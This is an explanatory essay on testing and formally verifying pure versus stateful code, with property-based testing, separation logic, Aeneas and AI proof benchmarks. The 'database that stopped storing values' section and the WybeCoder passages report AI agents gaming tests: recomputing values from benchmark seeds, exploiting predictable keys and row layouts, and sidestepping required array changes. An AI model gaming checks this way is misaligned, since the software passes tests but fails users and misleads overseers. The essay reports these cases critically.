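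Rewriting the operations as pure functions lets the tester start from any possible balance, though it doesn't reduce the number of possible balances. If a function takes the old accounts and returns the new ones, the tester can pass in an overdrawn account without first finding a series of calls that produces one. The risk is passing in data that the real program could never produce, and then investigating a failure that no user would see.

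### One rule, two transfers

Here is the rule that a transfer preserves the total, written for both versions of the transfer code with Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing:

```python
names = st.sampled_from(["A", "B", "C"])
money = st.integers(0, 100)

@given(names, names, money)
def test_transfer(source, dest, amount):
    accounts = {"A": 100, "B": 100, "C": 100}
    transfer(accounts, source, dest, amount)
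    assert sum(accounts.values()) == 300

@given(money, money, money)
def test_transfer_pure(source_balance, dest_balance, amount):
    result = transfer_pure(source_balance, dest_balance, amount)
    assert sum(result) == source_balance + dest_balance
```

The first two lines define *generators*, which supply the inputs, and the `assert` lines are the oracles. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. When an input fails, Hypothesis *shrinks* it by searching for a simpler input that still fails.

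The pure version passes on every input. The stateful version fails only when a nonzero amount is transferred from an account to itself. With three accounts to choose from, 100 random inputs are almost certain to include such a case, and Hypothesis would probably shrink it to a transfer of 1 from A to A. But if the tester had made the generator choose two different accounts, the test would never fail.

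If the whole program still creates or loses money, the pure function's success tells the tester that the fault must lie in its caller.

The rule also misses some bugs. If you swap the plus and minus signs in `transfer_pure`, money moves from the destination to the source, but the total stays the same and the test still passes. You can look for gaps like this with *mutation testing*, which makes small deliberate changes to the code and checks whether any test fails.

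### Where does the right answer come from?

Naziri and colleagues also sorted 500 of the tests for their ten programs by type of oracle. A coding agent running Claude Opus 5 had written the tests.

Of the tests, 54% checked a condition on a single outcome, such as whether a list is in order. Another 21% compared two runs whose inputs differed in a known way. For a bank, such a test could check that transferring 10 and then 20 has the same effect as transferring 30. A further 19% compared the result with an independent implementation's. Most of the rest checked that an operation followed by its inverse gives back the original value.

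Two runs of a pure function are easier to compare because one call can't affect the next. With stateful code, the tester has to restore the starting state between runs, or the results may differ for reasons unrelated to the rule being tested.

Good oracles matter a great deal in practice. Of the 180 bugs that Naziri and colleagues reported to the programs' maintainers, 156 were wrong results and only 24 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs, which a tester can notice without knowing the right answer.

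An oracle can check only what the tester can observe. One of the ten programs, cronie, runs commands at scheduled times. Its manual explains which lines of a configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but cronie doesn't report how it classified a given line. The agent got around this by using cronie's limit of 1,000 settings. Its test writes 1,000 settings followed by the line in question, and an error means cronie read that line as one more setting. If the tester could call a pure function that classified a single line, the function would return "setting" or "job" directly.

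### How do you test something that has to remember?

A database has to keep state, so testing it requires sequences of calls. Testers can compare it with a *model*, a much simpler program that should give the same answers. For a *key-value store*, which keeps one value under each key, a Python dictionary can serve as the model. The test generates a random series of commands, applies each one to both programs and compares the replies.

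Suppose a store keeps old versions of each value, and its delete command removes only the newest one:

| Command | Model replies | Store replies |
|---|---|---|
| Put 1 under "k" | done | done |
| Put 2 under "k" | done | done |
| Delete "k" | done | done |
| Get "k" | nothing | 1 |

A test that saved one value, deleted it and looked it up would miss this bug, but random sequences of operations over a few keys would soon trigger it.

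The model doesn't need to be fast, serve many users or survive a crash, so it can be short. In one test that Naziri and colleagues describe, the agent wrote a 92-line Python model based on cronie's manual and compared the model's list of upcoming jobs with cronie's. A job scheduled for Sundays, Tuesdays, Thursdays and Saturdays also appeared in cronie's list at midnight on a Monday. The model could have been wrong if the agent had misread the manual, but here it was right, and the maintainers confirmed all 13 cronie bugs that the researchers reported.

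### How good are agents at writing these tests?

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues had an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 test 100 popular Python packages. The agent wrote 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 reports, taken from the 80% that a model had rated highest, and judged that 56% of the 50 described real bugs. Each report cost $5.56, which at that rate is about $10 per real bug.

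One of the bugs came from confusing a side effect with a result. A function was supposed to compute different codes for different inputs, but it gave every list the same code because it used the return value of Python's `sort` method, which sorts the list in place and returns `None`. Checking that different inputs gave different codes exposed the bug, which a test of only one list might have missed.

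Agents also write tests that fail when the program is correct. When Naziri and colleagues inspected 30 of the distinct failures from the Opus 5 tests, only 9 came from real bugs. The rest included tests for behavior that the documentation didn't guarantee.

To measure how many bugs agents miss, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked agents to find them with property-based tests. The share they found depended on what it took to trigger the bug:

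| What triggers the bug | Average of eight models | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One condition on the input | 66% | 88% |
| Several conditions at once | 60% | 83% |
| A rule that spans several calls | 51% | 76% |

This is roughly consistent with sequences of calls being harder to test, but it doesn't cleanly compare pure and stateful code. The third group includes some rules that compare separate runs, which can apply to pure functions too. Jing and colleagues also left out any bug that a test could expose only with files, network connections or a clock, so the results don't cover the side effects that are hardest to test.

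In a sample of the failures, 31% came from tests that discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% came from generators whose range of values was too narrow. Those are the same kinds of mistake as testing transfers only between different accounts.

The number of bugs found also depended on the prompt. When Jing and colleagues asked Opus 4.8 only for a failing test, it usually stopped after exposing one bug, and found 39% of the bugs overall. When they told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, it found 81%.

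### What does a mock leave out?

Testers often avoid setting up a real database or network service by using a *mock*, a stand-in object that the test controls. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but they can let a test pass without testing the part that is broken.

Suppose the bank's accounts are in a database, and a test replaces the database with a mock that returns 100 for the first read and 50 for the second. The test calls `transfer` to move 30 and checks that the code writes 70 and then 80. It passes even if the source and destination are the same account, because the mock doesn't store balances and returns 100 and then 50 whichever account the code reads.

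Agents seem to use mocks somewhat more than people do. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million changes that programmers and agents made in 2025 to 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among the changes that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others. In projects where agents were more active, the gap was slightly smaller (36% to 28%).

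Hora and Robbes detected mocks by looking for names containing words such as "mock" and "fake", and they didn't check whether each mock was justified. Agents may also have worked on different kinds of code. So the figures don't show that agents use too many mocks, or that their tests miss more bugs as a result.

A pure function needs no mock, because the test can pass in the data it needs directly. For code that must talk to other services, a team can build a more faithful imitation than a mock. simonw's *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* reports that StrongDM had agents write working copies of Slack, Jira and other services from their public documentation. The copies reproduce the services' observable behaviour, including unusual cases, and the company can run thousands of scenarios against them per hour. They can still differ from the real services wherever the documentation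 is wrong or an agent misread it.

### What if a test fails only sometimes?

A *flaky* test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Common causes are timing, the clock, the network and data left over from another test. Oren Eini, who runs the database company RavenDB, describes tests that pass 999 times in 1,000 and then fail for no apparent reason. RavenDB has more than 32,000 tests. If 1,000 of them each failed that often, independently, about 63% of full runs would include at least one false alarm. After that many false alarms, programmers may start to ignore real failures, and an agent might change code that was already correct.

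A pure function always gives the same result for the same arguments, so a test with fixed inputs and fixed pass criteria can't be flaky. A property-based test can be flaky even for a pure function, because it draws new inputs on each run and may only occasionally hit one that fails. Once it does, the tester can save that input and reproduce the failure every time. In stateful code, the arguments may not be enough to reproduce a failure, because it could also depend on which call finished first or on state left by an earlier test.

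### The database that stopped storing values

Tests check only a sample of a program's behavior, so a program can pass every test and still fail at its job. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) retells a case in which an agent made a key-value store about six times faster by no longer storing the data.

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) gives the original account. The researchers built Jitskit, a system in which agents repeatedly redesign a store to make it faster, and tests check each new version. After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed jumped. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that looks up values.

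The test data came from a standard benchmark that computes each value from its key and a small number called a *seed*. The agent had noticed this, so its program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on each read. The recomputed values matched what the benchmark had written, so the tests passed.

The memory savings could be large. One specification in Liu and colleagues' paper has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, and a memory limit of 8 GB. At 16 bytes each, the seeds would take 4 GB.

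In effect, the agent had replaced stored state with a pure function that computes each value from the key and seed. A test that checks only the replies can't detect this as long as the formula produces the expected values. With real users' data, the formula would return wrong values.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, trace the failure to two gaps. The requirements didn't include keeping whatever values users supply, and the benchmark's values were predictable, unlike those of real users. The first gap is debatable, because Liu and colleagues' basic correctness rule was that looking up a key returns the last value saved under it. If that rule covers every possible value, the trick already violates it, so a better generator of test values might have been enough. Liu and colleagues recommend using values that the program can't reconstruct, along with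 tests that restart the store or put it under memory pressure.

Pure code can exploit the tests in the same way. A store usually chooses a slot for each value by applying a *hash function* to its key, which spreads all kinds of keys across the slots. On another set of test data, Jitskit's agent dropped the hash function and used the last binary digits of the key. That calculation is pure, and it worked because the test keys were closely packed whole numbers, so each got its own slot. With more varied keys, several could land in one slot, and the store would return wrong results without reporting an error.

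Similar tricks appear even in software that comes with a proof. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026) examines GenDB-V, a database engine that agents wrote and formally verified. In one version, the agents made some queries very fast by using the fact that the benchmark places customer number k in row k − 1. The code checks whether the data follows this pattern, so the shortcut is compatible with a proof that the answers are correct. However, the benchmark speed is a poor guide to the engine's performance on data arranged differently.

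## Why is a proof about a pure function simpler than a proof about a loop?

Purity can also make a program easier to prove correct. Adding up a list of numbers is a small enough task that we can prove both a pure function and a loop correct and compare the work each proof takes.

### The sum as a recursive function

Write `x : xs` for a list whose first item is x and whose remaining items are xs. Two equations define the total:

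- total([]) = 0
- total(x : xs) = x + total(xs)

Two more define how to join lists, written `++`:

- [] ++ ys = ys
- (x : xs) ++ ys = x : (xs ++ ys)

The claim is that total(xs ++ ys) = total(xs) + total(ys) for any two lists. You can prove it by *induction*, in two steps. First, you prove the claim when xs is empty. Then you prove that if it holds for some list xs, it also holds after you add one item to the front of xs. You can build any list by adding items to an empty one, so the claim holds for every list.

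If xs is empty, the left side is total([] ++ ys), which equals total(ys). The right side is 0 + total(ys), which is the same. For the longer list, assume the claim for xs:

| Expression | Why it equals the line above |
|---|---|
| total((x : xs) ++ ys) | (start) |
| total(x : (xs ++ ys)) | definition of `++` |
| x + total(xs ++ ys) | definition of total |
| x + (total(xs) + total(ys)) | the assumption about xs |
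| (x + total(xs)) + total(ys) | regrouping an addition |
| total(x : xs) + total(ys) | definition of total |

Each line swaps an expression for an equal one. This is safe because total(xs) is the same number wherever it appears. With the stateful bank balance from the first section, the same withdrawal returned 5 and then −15, so two identical calls can't be treated as equal. *WybeCoder* similarly says that correctness is typically easiest to prove in functional languages because there are no side effects to track.

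The proof relies on ordinary arithmetic. The regrouping step fails with the floating-point numbers that computers use for decimals, because (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results.

### The sum as a loop

Here is the imperative version, for an array `b` of `n` numbers:

```python
s = 0
i = 0
while i != n:
    s = s + b[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The usual way to prove such code correct goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). A *Hoare triple*, written {P} S {Q}, states that if the *precondition* P is true before the code S runs, then the *postcondition* Q is true afterwards. Here P says that `b` has n items, and Q says that s = b[0] + … + b[n − 1].

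The loop can run any number of times, so a proof can't go through the passes one by one. It needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Wilcox and Zatloukal (2022), in *Reasoning about Loops*, prove this same loop correct with the invariant s = b[0] + … + b[i − 1], which says that the running total equals the sum of the items already visited. There are three things to check:

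1. The invariant holds at the start. Both `s` and `i` are 0, and the sum of no items is 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. If s = b[0] + … + b[i − 1] at the top of the loop, adding b[i] makes s = b[0] + … + b[i]. Then `i` goes up by 1, so the last item added is now b[i − 1] and the invariant holds again.
3. It gives the right result at the end. The loop stops when i = n, and replacing i with n in the invariant gives Q.

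If you swapped the two lines in the loop's body, the first pass would skip b[0], and the check that each pass preserves the invariant would fail.

These checks show that the result is right if the loop stops. You also have to prove that it stops. It does, because n − i starts at zero or more and falls by 1 on each pass, and the loop ends when n − i reaches zero. You have to prove that the recursive function stops too, but each call gets a shorter list, and proof assistants can usually confirm that automatically.

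### How different are the two proofs?

The two proofs have a lot in common, because checking that the invariant holds at the start and that each pass preserves it is itself an induction on the number of passes. But the proof about the loop takes some extra work.

To write a proof about a loop, someone has to find the invariant. You can find the other statements in the proof almost mechanically, according to *Hoare Logic, Part II*, a chapter of the textbook Software Foundations. An invariant can also be true but useless. For example, "s is a whole number" holds at the start and after every pass (if the items are whole numbers), but it doesn't show whether the total is right. The lecture notes *Loop invariants* call this kind of invariant "hopelessly weak".

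Facts can also stop being true when variables change. Wilcox and Zatloukal give the example of a program that sets w to x + y, then x to 4, then y to 3. At the end, w still holds the sum of the old values of x and y, but if you combine the facts w = x + y, x = 4 and y = 3, you will wrongly conclude that w is 7. In pure code, x and y never change, so w = x + y stays true.

The recursive definition also saves work because it is almost its own specification. The loop's proof shows only that the loop computes the sum, so you would still need the algebra in the table to prove the claim about joined lists for the loop.

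However, not every pure function is this convenient. Here is a recursive sum that imitates the loop by carrying a running total:

- total_acc(acc, []) = acc
- total_acc(acc, x : xs) = total_acc(acc + x, xs)

A direct proof by induction that total_acc(0, xs) = total(xs) fails. Adding an item x to the front of the list turns the left side into total_acc(x, xs), but the induction hypothesis only covers a running total of 0. You have to prove the more general statement that total_acc(acc, xs) = acc + total(xs) for every starting value acc. Finding that statement takes the same kind of insight as finding a loop invariant, even though the function is pure.

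### What has to stay the same?

The summing loop changes only its own local variables. If code changes stored objects that other names may refer to, a proof must also cover what the code leaves unchanged. Jensen (2014), in *Enabling Concise and Modular Specifications in Separation Logic*, describes this as what makes such programs difficult both to prove formally and to understand informally. This difficulty is called the *frame problem*, a name borrowed from artificial intelligence research.

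For the stateful `transfer`, a full specification might say:

- Before: the source and destination are different accounts, holding a and b.
- After: the source holds a − x, the destination holds b + x, and every other account holds what it held before.

Requiring the accounts to be different rules out the self-transfer bug. Without the clause about other accounts, a function that also emptied a third account would meet the specification. `transfer_pure` needs neither condition, since it can't change any account.

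These conditions multiply as programs grow. If ten names must all refer to different objects, each of the 45 pairs must refer to two different objects. *Separation Logic* (Reynolds, 2002) gives the example of a program that reverses a list by changing each item's link to point to the previous item. The loop invariant describes two lists, one already reversed and one still to be reversed. The program malfunctions if the two lists share any items, so the invariant must also rule this out. If a third list has to stay unchanged, the invariant needs another condition, that this list shares no items with the other two.

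*Separation logic* builds these conditions into a new symbol. P ∗ Q means that memory splits into two parts with no overlap, where P is true of one part and Q is true of the other. If source ↦ a means "the memory cell called source holds a", the specification of the transfer becomes:

{source ↦ a ∗ dest ↦ b} transfer {source ↦ a − x ∗ dest ↦ b + x}

This rules out a self-transfer automatically, because one cell can't be in both parts.

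The *frame rule* covers the other accounts. If you have proved {P} S {Q}, the rule lets you conclude {P ∗ R} S {Q ∗ R}, where R describes any separate part of memory and mentions no variable that S assigns to. The proof about the transfer stays the same even if R describes a million other accounts.

The rule would be wrong with an ordinary "and" in place of ∗. Reynolds's counterexample is a command that stores 4 in the cell called x. If the cell called y held 3 beforehand, the altered rule would imply that it still holds 3 afterwards, but it will hold 4 if x and y are the same cell.

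Separation logic therefore makes local reasoning possible again for stateful code. O'Hearn (2019), in a review also called *Separation Logic*, says that proofs in this logic about lists and trees without much sharing resemble reasoning about purely functional programs. He also reports that Infer, a tool based on the logic, was catching thousands of bugs a month at Facebook, though it checks for much less than full correctness.

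More sharing makes the proofs even harder. Reynolds describes a procedure that copies a tree by copying each of its two branches. If the branches are separate, the frame rule guarantees that copying one doesn't change the other. The rule doesn't apply if they share a part, and the obvious specification is then too weak to rule out damage to the second branch. Reynolds had to add to the specification that anything true of the original tree before the copying remains true afterwards.

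### Wayne's challenge

Hillel Wayne, a writer and consultant on formal methods, was tired of hearing that functional code is easier to reason about. He wrote three imperative functions, proved them correct in a tool called Dafny, and challenged people to write functional versions and prove those correct (Wayne, 2018, *The Great Theorem Prover Showdown*). Tests and informal arguments didn't count.

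| Task | What the function returns | Tools used in the functional replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leftpad | A text, padded on the left to a given length | Liquid Haskell, Agda, Rocq (then called Coq), F*, Isabelle, Idris, Dafny |
| Unique | The distinct numbers in a list | Agda, Liquid Haskell, Dafny, Idris, Rocq |
| Fulcrum | The place to cut a list so that the sums of the two parts are as close as possible | Isabelle, Liquid Haskell, Dafny, Agda |

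For the list 5, 5, 10, the answer to Fulcrum is to cut after the second number. The function also had to run in time proportional to the length of the list, so it couldn't add up both parts again for every cut, although the Agda version used brute force. An efficient solution stores partial sums and proves facts about them. Wayne chose this task to be harder for functional programmers, because he finds such facts easier to prove with loop invariants than with recursion and accumulators.

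Many people said the challenge would be easy and then found it wasn't. Most early Leftpad proofs left out part of the specification, and most solutions that people called obviously correct were wrong. Wayne made mistakes too. His specification for Unique would have accepted 1, 2, 99 as the answer for 1, 2, 2, and his first version of Fulcrum was too slow.

Wayne had never proved code correct before, though he had a maths degree and used another formal language for a living. He needed about an hour for each of the first two tasks and three hours for Fulcrum. David Turner produced the first functional proof of Fulcrum two days later and called it "way harder than expected". The two-day gap doesn't show how long Turner worked on the proof, so it can't fairly be compared with Wayne's three hours.

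Wayne concluded that the general claim is wrong and that which style is easier depends on the problem. He accepted that functional code might be easier to reason about for many more problems, but thought this was probably wrong too. Some people objected that any loop can be turned into a recursive function. He agreed, but replied that the loop's invariant doesn't turn into a proof about the recursive function, so you have to redo the specification and the proof. The total_acc example shows this difficulty on a small scale.

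His challenge refutes the claim that functional code is always easier to prove correct, but it can't show which style is easier more often, because it covers only three tasks that he picked himself.

They also provide little evidence about shared state. James Wilcox, who has worked on Dafny, suggested that imperative code is harder because of the *heap*, the region of memory where several names can refer to one object. Ranjit Jhala, who develops Liquid Haskell, agreed and remarked that Wayne's Dafny examples were mostly functional programming anyway. All three tasks take values and return a result without changing anything the caller holds, so by the definition used here, Wayne's functions are pure even though they contain loops. The challenge therefore compares loops with recursion and does not test the argument from aliasing and the frame problem.

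### How much of the proof can a tool do?

Using Dafny probably helped Wayne. The programmer writes the specification and the invariants, and Dafny works out what remains to be proved and passes it to an *SMT solver*, a program that automatically decides many logical and arithmetic formulas. For the summing loop, the programmer would mainly have to supply the invariant, and the solver could probably do all three checks.

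Someone proving a pure function correct in a proof assistant may have to write more by hand, including helper facts called *lemmas*. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that in CompCert, a C compiler written and proved correct in Rocq, the proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler. The proofs are that long even though Rocq's programming language is functional.

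However, this is more a difference between tools than between styles. Liquid Haskell uses an SMT solver on functional code, and one person answered Wayne's challenge with recursive functions in Dafny. Dafny users still have to add hints when the solver gets stuck, and *WybeCoder* points out that the solver's failures give little guidance on what to add.

One of *WybeCoder*'s examples suggests that the loop isn't always the hard part. GPT-5 wrote a loop that adds up the fourth powers of the first n odd numbers, with an invariant that gives the running total as a formula. The automatic tools proved that each pass preserves the invariant. The remaining step was to show that the invariant's formula matched the specification's, which amounts to multiplying out (2n − 1)(12n² − 7). That step took an 82-line proof, probably because subtraction on natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, which breaks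 some of the usual rules of algebra.

### Can a tool turn stateful code into pure functions?

Programmers often want to change data in place because it is faster. *WybeCoder* notes that a program can reach any item of an array in constant time, while the lists and trees of functional programs take longer to search as they grow. Rust allows changes in place but restricts aliasing, so people can translate many stateful programs into pure functions and prove properties of those functions instead.

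In Rust, every value has one owner. Other code can *borrow* the value through either any number of read-only references or a single reference that allows changes. While a reference that allows changes is in use, the program can't access the value under its original name. The compiler rejects ordinary code that breaks these rules.

Here is a transfer in Rust, where `&mut` marks a borrow that allows changes:

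```rust
fn transfer(source: &mut u64, dest: &mut u64, amount: u64) {
    *source = *source - amount;
    *dest = *dest + amount;
}
```

The compiler rejects a call that passes the same balance as both source and destination, because that would borrow it twice. The language now enforces the condition that the accounts are different, which the earlier proof had to state.

Ho and Protzenko (2022), in *Aeneas*, introduced a tool that uses these guarantees to translate Rust into pure functions. It would turn this transfer into something like the following Lean code:

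```lean
def transfer (source dest amount : U64) : Result (U64 × U64) := do
  let source1 ← source - amount
  let dest1 ← dest + amount
  return (source1, dest1)
```

This is nearly the same as `transfer_pure`, with no memory left to reason about. It uses `Result` because either step can fail, for instance if the source holds less than the amount.

Ownership doesn't prevent every version of the bug. Like the Python function, a Rust function could pick two accounts out of a collection by name. If it borrowed the whole collection once, the compiler would accept the code even if a caller passed the same name twice. Aeneas would translate the bug too, and a proof would again need the condition that the names differ.

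Aeneas turns loops into recursive functions, but someone still has to find the general statement that makes the proof by induction work.

The largest current use of Aeneas is at Microsoft. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified 16,680 lines of Rust written for SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. Some of this code is already in use and some is experimental. They proved that the code matches the published standards and never stops with a run-time error, and they found minor flaws in the process.

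The Lean code has 237,000 lines, about 14 for every line of Rust, so the proofs are long even without any reasoning about memory. AI agents wrote most of the proofs, and Lean checked them. People have to review the definitions of the standards and processor instructions, which total only about 2,800 lines.

State can complicate a proof even after the translation, as it did for SymCrypt's implementation of SHA-3, a method of computing a short fingerprint of data. The SHA-3 standard describes a single calculation on the whole input, but SymCrypt also lets a program supply the input in pieces and stores its progress between calls. To connect the two, the researchers added a proof-only record of all the bytes supplied so far.

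*Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) uses Aeneas to prove that a program does the same thing before and after refactoring. The proof relies on properties of the translated code also holding for the original Rust, which nobody has fully proved. *Sound Borrow-Checking for Rust via Symbolic Semantics* (Ho, Fromherz and Protzenko, 2024) proved that Aeneas's model of borrowing agrees with a conventional model of memory, but left the correctness of the translation itself to future work. *Corten* (2026), which compares tools for verifying Rust, reports that this proof is still missing.

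Ho, Fournet and colleagues list concurrency and *interior mutability* among the features that Aeneas doesn't support. Interior mutability lets a Rust program change a value through a shared reference. A billing object that many requests can change at once would normally need both features. To prove such code correct, someone has to model those parts by hand or use a method that handles shared memory directly, such as separation logic.

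## Do models prove functional programs correct more often than imperative ones?

Proofs about pure functions are often easier for people, but models could still succeed more often with imperative code, for instance if they have better tools for it. The closest test is *WybeCoder*, a system from researchers at Meta and several universities. In March 2026, the researchers asked models to write imperative programs with proofs, using tasks that others had designed for functional code.

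The tasks come from two benchmarks, Verina (189 tasks) and Clever (161). Each task gives a formal specification of a short program in Lean, and the model must write the program and prove that it meets the specification. The researchers translated the specifications for Velvet, a tool inside Lean that lets programs use loops and changing variables. They call the translated Clever benchmark Clever-Loom.

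### How does WybeCoder prove a loop correct?

The model writes a program and its loop invariants. Velvet turns these into *proof obligations*, statements that together imply the program is correct. For the summing loop in the previous section, one obligation would be that each pass preserves the invariant. An SMT solver tries to prove every obligation, and agents then try to prove the rest step by step in Lean.

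An agent that gets stuck can request a change to the program or its invariants, for instance when an invariant is true but too weak. Each invariant has a name, so the system can keep the proofs that the change didn't affect.

In a simpler method, one agent writes the program and the proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. On Verina, this did better for three of the four leading models tested.

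### What happened when functional code didn't count?

Velvet programs can call any pure Lean function. In early runs, models often did the whole computation in such a call and wrapped it in an imperative method, which the researchers call *functional leakage*. Here is a simplified version of one of their examples, a program that counts the numbers below a threshold:

```lean
return numbers.foldl step 0
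```

The function `foldl` goes through the numbers with an accumulator that starts at 0, and `step` adds 1 to it for each number below the threshold. An imperative version would look more like this:

```lean
let mut count := 0
let mut i := 0
while i < numbers.size
  invariant i ≤ numbers.size
  invariant count = (numbers.take i).foldl step 0
do
  count := step count numbers[i]!
  i := i + 1
return count
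```

The second invariant says that `count` is right for the first `i` numbers. It uses `foldl` too, but only in the proof.

Functional leakage explains the drop in GPT-5's score from 75.1% to 51.9%, mentioned earlier. The higher score, on Verina, counted both kinds of program. For the lower score, a language model rejected programs that relied on functional calls for their main computation, which left 98 solved tasks instead of 142.

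This drop may not be due to mutable state, because the way the programs were judged changed along with their style. In the counting example, the specification contains the expression `numbers.foldl step 0`. The functional program just copies it, so the proof only has to show that an expression equals itself. The model hasn't had to find an algorithm or show that one works, so its success is little evidence of how easy functional programs are to prove correct.

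The researchers call this *specification leakage* and say it is common in Verina. Clever tries to prevent it by using specifications that can't be run as programs, but this doesn't always work. Its specification of the Fibonacci numbers describes how each number follows from the two before it, which a model can easily turn into a recursive function.

The judge's rule also largely prevented models from using Lean's library. A model that calls a library function can use existing proofs about it. If it has to write its own loop, it has to prove those facts itself, but it would also have to do so for its own recursive function. A fair comparison would use specifications that don't contain the answer and make the model write its own algorithm in both styles.

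### Which imperative programs could the models prove?

These are the results of the simpler method, with up to 16 agents per task and 32 turns per agent:

| Model | Verina | Clever-Loom |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 32.8% |

The Verina scores include about a dozen tasks in which the model proved that no program could meet the specification, so about 128 of the 140 tasks that Opus solved ended with a verified program.

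The models reliably handled simple calculations, searches through a list and brute-force algorithms. They rarely solved tasks that involved many changes to an array, and when they did, they sometimes did so by avoiding the changes. One task was to move elements within an array, but the agent added them to the end of an array instead.

Sorting was at the limit of what the models could do. They often proved simple methods such as insertion sort correct, but not Heapsort or versions of Quicksort and Mergesort that use little extra memory. The researchers then split these three algorithms into smaller procedures and wrote a specification for each procedure. With that help, Opus 4.5 completed the Heapsort proof using 357 agents, but the hardest part of Quicksort and of Mergesort remained unproved.

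These failures fit the idea that mutation makes proofs harder, but they also occurred on the hardest algorithms in the set. The researchers didn't have the same models prove functional versions of those algorithms.

*WybeCoder* concludes that models verify imperative code about as well as functional code, but the evidence is thin. The company Harmonic had already reported 96.8% on the functional version of Verina in December 2025, well above any imperative score. That result doesn't control for specifications that contain the answer, so it doesn't show that functional code is easier either.

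### Why did models do so much better in Dafny than in Lean?

In an earlier benchmark, models seem to have done better with imperative code. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs in Dafny, Verus (a tool for verifying Rust) and Lean. Lean is a functional language, while programmers mostly write imperative code in the other two. The share of tasks that at least one model solved was 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean.

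The tasks weren't quite the same in each language, but many came from the same sources:

| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | 87.3% | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| DafnyBench | 71.9% | 34.8% | 34.1% |
| NumpySimple | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
| NumpyTriple | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| BigNum | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |

Dafny is far ahead in every row, so the choice of tasks can't explain its lead, but that choice does explain much of the gap between Verus and Lean. Lean did better than Verus on two of the five sources, and its worst result was on NumpyTriple, which makes up a quarter of the Lean tasks. Without NumpyTriple, Lean's overall rate would be about 33% and Verus's about 40%.

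Bursuc and colleagues think models did badly on NumpyTriple because it relies on a new Lean feature for proving Hoare triples. Hoare's method was designed for imperative code, so this result is hardly evidence that models find functional programs harder to prove correct.

Results for Dafny and Verus differ more than those for Verus and Lean, even though Dafny and Verus both use solvers to verify mostly imperative code. One reason is that Rust's integers have a fixed size, so a Verus proof that a sum is correct must also show that the sum fits. Dafny's integers have no size limit. *AlgoVeri* (2026), which set matching tasks in the same three languages, also found that models did best in Dafny. It adds that Dafny manages memory for the programmer, while Verus has stricter syntax and appears less often in training data.

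Dafny leads Lean partly because its solver leaves the model less of the proof to write. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that training matters too, because models have mostly seen Lean used for mathematics. For most tasks, they gave each model only five attempts. The models saw what remained to be proved only after each complete attempt, whereas a person writing a Lean proof sees it after every step.

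Purity may have helped the models in Lean, but this experiment can't show by how much, because the tools, training and feedback all differed as well. Dafny also has pure functions, so a success in Dafny isn't necessarily a success with imperative code.

The results aren't equally trustworthy, either. With Dafny, you have to trust that a large amount of software, including the solver, is free of bugs. Lean checks every finished proof with a small program called the *kernel*, so a bug in its proof-writing tools can't make it accept a false proof. But Dafny is no longer the only tool that offers the convenience of a solver. Slides by Lean (2026) give preliminary results in which a new version of Velvet ran faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

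### Are these benchmarks still hard?

By late 2026, agents had solved most of these small tasks. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes EasyProver, an agent system that uses an off-the-shelf model. In October it settled all 189 Verina tasks, either by proving a solution correct or by proving that the task was faulty. Thirteen months earlier, nine models together had solved a quarter of them. Both results used functional Lean, so purity can't have held the earlier models back.

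Feedback from Lean seems to explain much of the difference. *Eureka* (2026) reports that general-purpose models without this feedback prove 10.6% to 19.6% of Verina's tasks, even with 128 attempts per task. The agent systems it lists, which revise their work after reading Lean's messages, all prove at least 84.7%. They may also use better models and more computing power, so feedback is probably not the only reason.

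Clever is also nearly solved, if tasks with arguably faulty specifications are excluded. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited it in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, using agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 specifications. On the tasks without such errors, the agents succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

Agents have made similar progress with imperative programs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that agents have proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust. The median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model than the best available, proved the fifty hardest theorems at a low effort setting.

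When agents can prove nearly all small programs correct in both functional and imperative styles, success rates on those programs no longer show which style is easier. The effort the proofs take might show this, but only if someone measured it on the same tasks in both styles.

One programmer's experience suggests that style still makes some difference. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean program that unpacks files in the Zstandard format. Part of it builds a decoding table, and the blogger wanted proof of four properties of that table, including that it always has the right size. Several models could prove them in about 20 minutes. But the blogger had written much of the table-building code in Lean's imperative mode, which is harder to write proofs about, and the models had to change it first.

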